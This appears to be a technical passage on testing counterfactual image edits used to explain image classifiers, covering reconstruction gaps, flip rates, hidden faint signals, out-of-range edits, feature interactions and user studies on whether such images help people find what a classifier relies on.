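In an invented example, a retinal classifier gives a disease logit of 1.5 for a photograph, −0.7 for its reconstruction, and −1.0 after an edit that removes a few yellow deposits. The total change of −2.5 is the sum of the reconstruction gap (−2.2) and the edit effect (−0.3). The classifier already labels the reconstruction healthy, although every deposit is still there, so someone who saw only the photograph and the edited image would wrongly attribute the change in label to the deposits.

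The gap between photographs and their reconstructions also inflates flip rates. Suppose the classifier labels 200 photographs diseased but labels 60 of their reconstructions healthy before any edit. The edit then flips ten more. The flip rate is 35% (70 of 200) if the edited images are compared with the photographs, but 7% (10 of 140) if they are compared with the reconstructions.

The second bracket gives the effect on the reconstruction. The effect on the photograph could differ if the decoder has lost something that alters the classifier's response to the edit. One can check this by adding the lost detail, x − x′, to the edited image and comparing the classifier's score for the result with its score for the photograph. This works for changes in colour or brightness, but an edit that moves an outline leaves traces of the old outline in the image.

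Some decoders reconstruct the original image exactly. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) used an invertible neural network, which turns an image into features and turns those features back into the same image. DiDAE, the system in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, gets exact reconstructions from a diffusion model by storing the noise that each denoising step needs. But that noise stays fixed during the edit, like MoPaDi's noise code, and may contain information the classifier uses.

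### What editing adds to a correlation

In unedited images, a property can correlate with the classifier's score because both depend on something else. Changing only that property and rerunning the classifier rules this out.

Sixt and colleagues show the difference on drawn images of two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Each consists of eight blocks, and one pair of legs sits further inwards on a Peeky than on a Stretchy. The researchers also correlated block shape and colour with the class. When the leg position is clear, Peekies mostly have cubic blocks and Stretchies mostly round ones, but when it is ambiguous, block shape does not indicate the class. Colour differs between the animals mainly in the ambiguous cases, where it helps a classifier most.

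Because a program draws the animals, the researchers could change one property at a time and rerun their classifier.

| Property changed | Predictions that flipped | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.307 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.006 |

R² is the share of the variation in the logit change that a straight-line relationship with the property explains. The edits show that this classifier relies more on colour than on block shape, although comparing the classes would suggest the opposite, because shape differs more visibly between the animals over the whole data set. Flip rates alone can mislead, since background colour flipped nearly as many predictions as block shape, but in no consistent direction.

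With real photographs, the analyst edits a code instead of a drawing program's settings, and an effect calculated from the code may not hold for the decoded image. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* describes a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats whose training images were selected so that a jet of water would indicate a fireboat. The researchers approximated the classifier with a linear formula and used the formula to predict which edits would change the predicted class. Then they decoded the edited codes into images, ran the real classifier on them, and encoded the images again to check that the intended feature had changed.

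For the direction that controls the water jet, the formula predicted 444 flips, and 92 passed all the checks. For a direction that naming software had labelled "hertfordshire", the formula predicted 309 flips, and only 4 passed. A ranking based on the codes alone would have put this nearly irrelevant direction second. Either the linear approximation or the decoder could have caused the losses, and the counts don't show which.

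A confirmed flip shows that a feature affects one classifier, not that it causes the class in the world. In *Explainability Requires Interactivity*, Kirchler, Graf and colleagues (2021) added make-up to a portrait, and a smile classifier went from uncertain to confident that the person was smiling. Make-up doesn't make people smile, but Kirchler and colleagues suggest that female celebrities at public events are more likely both to wear make-up and to smile, which would confound make-up with smiling in the training photographs.

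### When the decoder leaves out a property

An edit can't reveal a property that the decoder doesn't draw. When StylEx's generator was trained without the classifier, the search didn't flip the classifier's decision on any retinal image. A weak decoder is also one possible reason why DISCOVER missed the inner cell mass of embryos.

A poor choice of edits can have the same result. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* tests a classifier that had learnt to rely on background brightness in images of drawn squares. Edits with an ordinary diffusion autoencoder, the kind that Preechakul and colleagues introduced, flipped none of the classifier's predictions in four training runs, while edits with DiDAE flipped most of them. The researchers attribute the autoencoder's failure to a fixed step size and to an encoder trained jointly with the decoder. A flip rate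 of zero is therefore poor evidence that a classifier ignores a property.

The quickest test is to run the classifier on unedited reconstructions. A second test is to train a new classifier only on reconstructions and compare its accuracy with one trained on the originals. Lower accuracy means the decoder has lost information about the class. Even if accuracy doesn't drop, the decoder may have lost one of several properties that indicate the same class.

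Planting a known signal in the images gives a clearer answer. In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) used handwritten digits with random new labels, where only a strip of ten pixels in the top-left corner indicates the label. An edit should therefore change the strip and leave the digit alone. An editing method based on an invertible network did this almost perfectly, while two methods that follow the classifier's gradient also altered the digit. A decoder that blurs the strip would fail this test, and the fault would be the decoder's, because the classifier has nothing else to use.

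### When a faint signal moves the score

An edited image can contain both a visible change and a pattern too faint to notice. Viewers then attribute the pattern's effect on the classifier to the visible change.

An early example comes from a CycleGAN that trained one network to turn aerial photographs into maps and another to turn the maps back into photographs, with a loss that penalises differences from the original photograph. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) noticed that black dots on a white roof came back in the right places, although the map showed only solid grey there. When they amplified the map's contrast, they found a faint pattern that carried the missing details. Adding random noise to the map with a standard deviation of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 ruined the reconstructed photograph, as did JPEG compression. Noise that varied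 slowly across the map did little damage, so most of the hidden information was in fine detail.

The two networks in a CycleGAN train together, so the second can learn to decode information that the first hides in its images. StylEx's classifier is fixed, so it can't learn a hidden code. But image classifiers often respond to faint patterns they weren't trained to detect, known as adversarial patterns, and StylEx's classifier loss can reward images that contain them. Chu and colleagues warn of this risk whenever one network is trained through another. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that such a pattern changes the decision without revealing anything about the concepts a model relies on.

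Testing edited images on a second classifier can show whether the edits work only on the first. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* does this with portraits that have an added copyright tag correlated with smiling. DiME, an editing method that guides a diffusion model with the classifier's gradient, flipped 88.5% of the predictions, but only 12.4% of those flips also occurred in the second model. The paper's own method, SCE, which searches with a smoothed copy of the classifier, flipped 94%, and all of those flips also occurred in the second model. However, the second model was a copy trained to imitate the first from different starting weights, so this result doesn't show that an independently trained classifier would respond the same way.

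Hvilshøj and colleagues trained a second classifier to check edits of make-up in portraits. One gradient-based method flipped 81% of the first classifier's predictions, and the second classifier agreed with 33% of those flips. It agreed with 83% of the flips from an even simpler gradient method, although those edits also looked unrealistic. Agreement can also depend on how the second classifier is trained. On handwritten digits, agreement on the same set of edits fell from 73% to 48% after they rescaled the pixel values and retrained the models.

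All these gradient-based methods search directly for changes that alter the classifier's output. Changing one latent feature of a trained generator gives less opportunity to exploit faint patterns, so the low percentages don't apply to StylEx or DISCOVER. Still, those percentages show that a flip rate measured on the classifier under study can't rule out the problem. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) makes a similar comparison for models that predict a number, such as age, by measuring how far a second model's predictions for the edited images differ from the first's.

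An edit that flips several classifiers may still be adversarial, because some adversarial patterns work on many networks. In the blond-hair test of *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, 96.5% of SCE's flips carried over to another model, but many of its edits added masks and textures to the faces. The researchers therefore give more weight to a test in which they add edited images to the training set, retrain the classifier and measure the share of its errors that disappears on a balanced set of real photographs. Retraining with SCE's edits removed 23% of the errors and retraining with DiDAE's removed about 36%, although fewer of DiDAE's flips carried over. The SCE figure comes from a single run, and the result also depends on who labels the edited images.

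Three cheaper tests suit a single latent feature:

- Compress or slightly blur both the reconstruction and the edited image, then score them again. If the effect disappears, it came from fine detail. That detail may be a hidden pattern, but it may also be real, such as a cat's whiskers.
- Restore the visibly changed region from the reconstruction and keep the rest of the edit. If the score still moves as much as before, the visible change was not responsible.
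- Run classifiers for other properties on both images. Hvilshøj and colleagues do this with the Label Variation Score, the average difference between such a classifier's predictions before and after the edit. Adding make-up should change the prediction for lipstick but hardly affect the one for smiling. This works only for properties that somebody has labelled.

### When a large step leaves the range of real images

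Large steps make a change easier to see, but a classifier's response to an image unlike any real one may have little to do with its usual behaviour. In DiDAE's tests on portraits, small fixed steps barely changed the picture, and large ones produced images that no longer looked like real faces. DiDAE therefore moves each feature to its lowest or highest value in a set of real images.

This keeps each feature in range but doesn't control the combination. Suppose two latent features have a correlation of 0.8, and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a code with values a and b, a distance from the mean that allows for the correlation ρ is

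$$d = \sqrt{\frac{a^2 - 2\rho ab + b^2}{1 - \rho^2}}$$

The code (2, 2) lies at a distance of 2.1 and the code (2, −2) at 6.3, although every value in both codes is 2 standard deviations from the mean. If an image starts at (2, 2) and the analyst lowers b to −2, the edited code combines values that hardly ever occur together in the data. The analyst could detect such edits by comparing the distances of edited codes with those of real ones, at least if the codes roughly follow a bell curve.

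In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, images of freight and passenger cars were edited along a direction for rail tracks. The edits often rearranged the whole scene, and some left only an empty track, which the classifier labelled "freight car". So tracks can sway this classifier, but an empty track belongs to neither class, and the label doesn't show how much tracks matter when a car is present. Real photographs suggest that they matter little, since the classifier got only one of 17 passenger cars with tracks wrong. Still, retraining it on the edited images raised its average accuracy across the groups from 96.4% to 97.2%, so the edits exposed a small but real weakness.

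Plotting the classifier's score against the step size helps show whether the effect depends on extreme images. If the score already moves in the same direction for small steps, it doesn't. If the score moves only near the end of the traversal, the analyst should find real images with similar values of the feature and check their scores.

Automatic measures of realism can mislead. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) explains that the Fréchet Inception Distance is biased when an edit changes only a few pixels, because the edited and original sets then contain nearly the same pictures. It therefore splits both sets in half and compares edited images only with real images other than their own originals. Hvilshøj and colleagues found that a measure based on autoencoders scored an almost completely black image better than a recognisable digit 8.

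*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) checks whether an edit that changes nothing returns the original image, whether an edit produces the property the user requested, and whether undoing the edit restores the original. The paper finds that edits can pass these checks and still look unsuccessful to a viewer, so it also measures realism and how little else has changed. One measure checks whether an edited image has moved away from its old class but is not as far from that class as real images of the new class are.

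### When properties matter only together

A classifier may hardly respond to either of two changes and respond strongly to both. Let the logit be −2.0 with neither change, −1.8 with change A, −1.7 with change B and 1.5 with both. Separately, the changes add 0.2 and 0.3. Together they add 3.5, which is 3.0 more than the sum. This excess is the interaction:

$$s_{AB} - s_A - s_B + s_{\text{neither}}$$

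Two changes interact when their combined effect on the logit differs from the sum of their separate effects. If each change alone raises the logit by 1.5 and the two together raise it by 3.0, the interaction is zero, even if the prediction flips only when both are present. Logits suit this test better than probabilities, which can make independent effects look like interactions.

Kirchler and colleagues found that combinations of properties mattered in a classifier of two yellow flowers, the black-eyed Susan and the sunflower. Making the flower's centre darker and slightly smaller, while keeping the petals nearly the same, changed the prediction to black-eyed Susan. But a large centre alone was not enough for that prediction, and a small one was not enough for sunflower. They conclude that no simple rule about one part of the flower describes the classifier. The edits covered only a handful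 of images and were not perfectly clean, so they show that single-property rules fail but do not establish the right rule.

Testing every pair is possible only for a short list of features. Ten latent features form 45 pairs, while the 6,048 style values in a large face generator form more than 18 million. Testing only pairs of top-ranked features misses features that have no effect by themselves. One could instead change random groups of features and look for groups whose joint effect differs from the sum of the single effects. Those groups can then be divided until only the responsible features remain. The groups must stay small, or the combined edit will produce images outside the range of real ones.

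DiDAE also edits features in pairs, lowering one and raising the other in the same step. It does this because its list of directions can be very long, and moving along just one of them within its natural range often can't change the prediction. On a classifier of crocodiles and lizards, pairs that changed the animal ranked above pairs that changed the surroundings. But detecting an interaction between two features also requires the scores for the two single edits.

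### How the systems check their edits

| System | What is varied | Who judges the edit | Main measure | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip bones (Zou and colleagues) | Class label | Separate classifier, also used to tune the model | Share assigned to the other sex | Researchers' own readings of six bones |
| ICAM-reg | Class part of the code | Independent classifier | Share assigned to the other age group | None reported |
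| DISSECT | One of several learned traversals | Same classifier; new ones for realism and distinctness | Five criteria | None reported |
| StylEx | One style value, or several together | Same classifier | Change in logit; flip rate | Matching and naming changes |
| DISCOVER | One latent feature | Same classifier | Correlation with the score | Embryologists named features |
| DiffEx for cells (Bourou and colleagues) | One learned direction | Same classifier | Change in probability | None reported |
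| DiffEx with words (Kazimi and colleagues) | One or two named properties | Same classifier | Change in average logit | Rating side effects; choosing the property |
| MoPaDi | Whole code | Same classifier and three others | Flip rate | Pathologists listed changes and judged realism |
| DiDAE (*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*) | One or two directions | Same classifier, with a check by re-encoding; other models in some tests | Confirmed flips; errors removed by retraining | No blinded study |
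| Invertible network (Sixt and colleagues) | Whole code | Same classifier | Correct answers by participants | Finding the relevant properties |

In half of these systems, the only test of the edits is the score from the classifier that the images are meant to explain. That score shows whether an edit affects the classifier, but not whether the effect comes from a visible property or a faint signal. Most of the tests with people measured whether they could recognise, name or rate an edit. People can do all of that and still be wrong about what the classifier uses.

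### Whether the images help people find what matters

Sixt and colleagues tested this directly with Peeky and Stretchy. They recruited 240 people online and gave each of them one of three kinds of explanation:

- Counterfactual images from the invertible network. Each row showed one animal as its features moved along the classifier's weights.
- A plain grid of 50 images in five columns, from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. It contained no edits at all.
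- Concepts, meaning example images with highlighted regions that correspond to patterns in the network's internal activity.

Participants watched three training videos and had to pass comprehension tests. They then decided whether each of five properties was relevant to the classifier and earned a bonus for each correct answer. The researchers preregistered their main hypotheses and tests. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task or copied their answers, they analysed 192 responses.

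| Property | Counterfactual images | Image grid | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 100.0% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| All | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

Overall, the counterfactual images did not do significantly better than the grid (P = 0.44), which needs no generative model. Concepts did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The counterfactual images did help people notice that leg position and colour mattered. Colour was hard to identify in the grid because some people expected every Peeky to be blue if colour mattered, and dropped the idea when they saw exceptions. A row that shows the same animal changing colour avoids that problem.

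But an edit can mislead people even when the decoder is exact. The counterfactual images also led more people to think the background mattered. Sixt and colleagues trained a separate network to measure the edits and found that the background had changed by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour. Of the participants who mentioned noticing the background change, 12 thought it meant the background was relevant and 9 dismissed it as too slight.

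These edits changed the whole latent code at once. Changing one latent feature at a time might have made it easier to separate background from colour, since people could have compared the score changes for each, but the study doesn't test that. Its animals were also new to everyone, whereas an ophthalmologist looking at retinas has knowledge that could help or mislead.

More recent work has often measured something else. *DEXTER* (2025) describes a system that generates images and written reports about a classifier's biases. In its study, 100 crowd workers compared generated images with highlighted regions of real ones and rated how well the reports reflected the presence or absence of gender bias in two classifiers. When rating the reports, they judged conclusions the system had already written, which is easier than working out the bias from pictures.

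*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* replaces people with a simulated user who knows the right answers, and measures how much a classifier improves after retraining on that user's corrections. This makes the test repeatable and removes people's bias towards explanations that match their expectations. But a simulated user with perfect knowledge won't mistake a slight change in the background for an important one, as a person might. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) leaves to future work whether clinicians find its images useful for auditing models. DiDAE's developers also say their evaluation lacks a blinded human study.

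### Letting users choose the edits

Kirchler and colleagues argue that people should choose the edits themselves. A fixed explanation encourages confirmation bias, because a viewer who expects a smile classifier to rely on the mouth will accept a heatmap centred on the mouth. In their interactive tool, the user forms a hypothesis, edits a picture to test it and immediately sees the classifier's new score. Users choose reference images and mix their styles into different layers of a StyleGAN2 generator, so they can take the lighting from one face and the expression from another.

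The smile classifier's heatmaps for five portraits highlighted mainly the mouth and, to a lesser extent, the eyes. But when Kirchler and colleagues closed an open mouth in two of the portraits, the classifier's confidence barely fell. In another portrait, darkening the skin and hair turned an uncertain prediction into a confident "not smiling", with almost no change around the mouth. The heatmaps did not clearly show this effect.

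They also compared the tool with automatic edits along a "make-up" direction learned from labelled faces. Those edits also changed face shape, facial hair and expression, which hid the effect of the make-up. A user can reject such a picture and try another, but an average over thousands of automatic edits includes all the bad ones.

The effects differed from face to face. Darker skin did not change the classifier's confidence in one smiling portrait, and in another, make-up appeared to lower the score for smiling. Even the chosen edits could change other features too. In the portrait with darker skin and hair, the eyes also became larger, which Kirchler and colleagues acknowledge may have influenced the classifier.

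Because users choose which edits to try, someone who tries 50 and remembers the three that worked can confirm almost any hypothesis. Kirchler and colleagues accept that confirmation bias may persist. They present case studies by the tool's developers but do not test whether other users reach correct conclusions. An analyst could reduce the risk by using the tool to form a hypothesis, writing down the expected direction of the effect, and then applying the same edit to new images that nobody has selected by eye.
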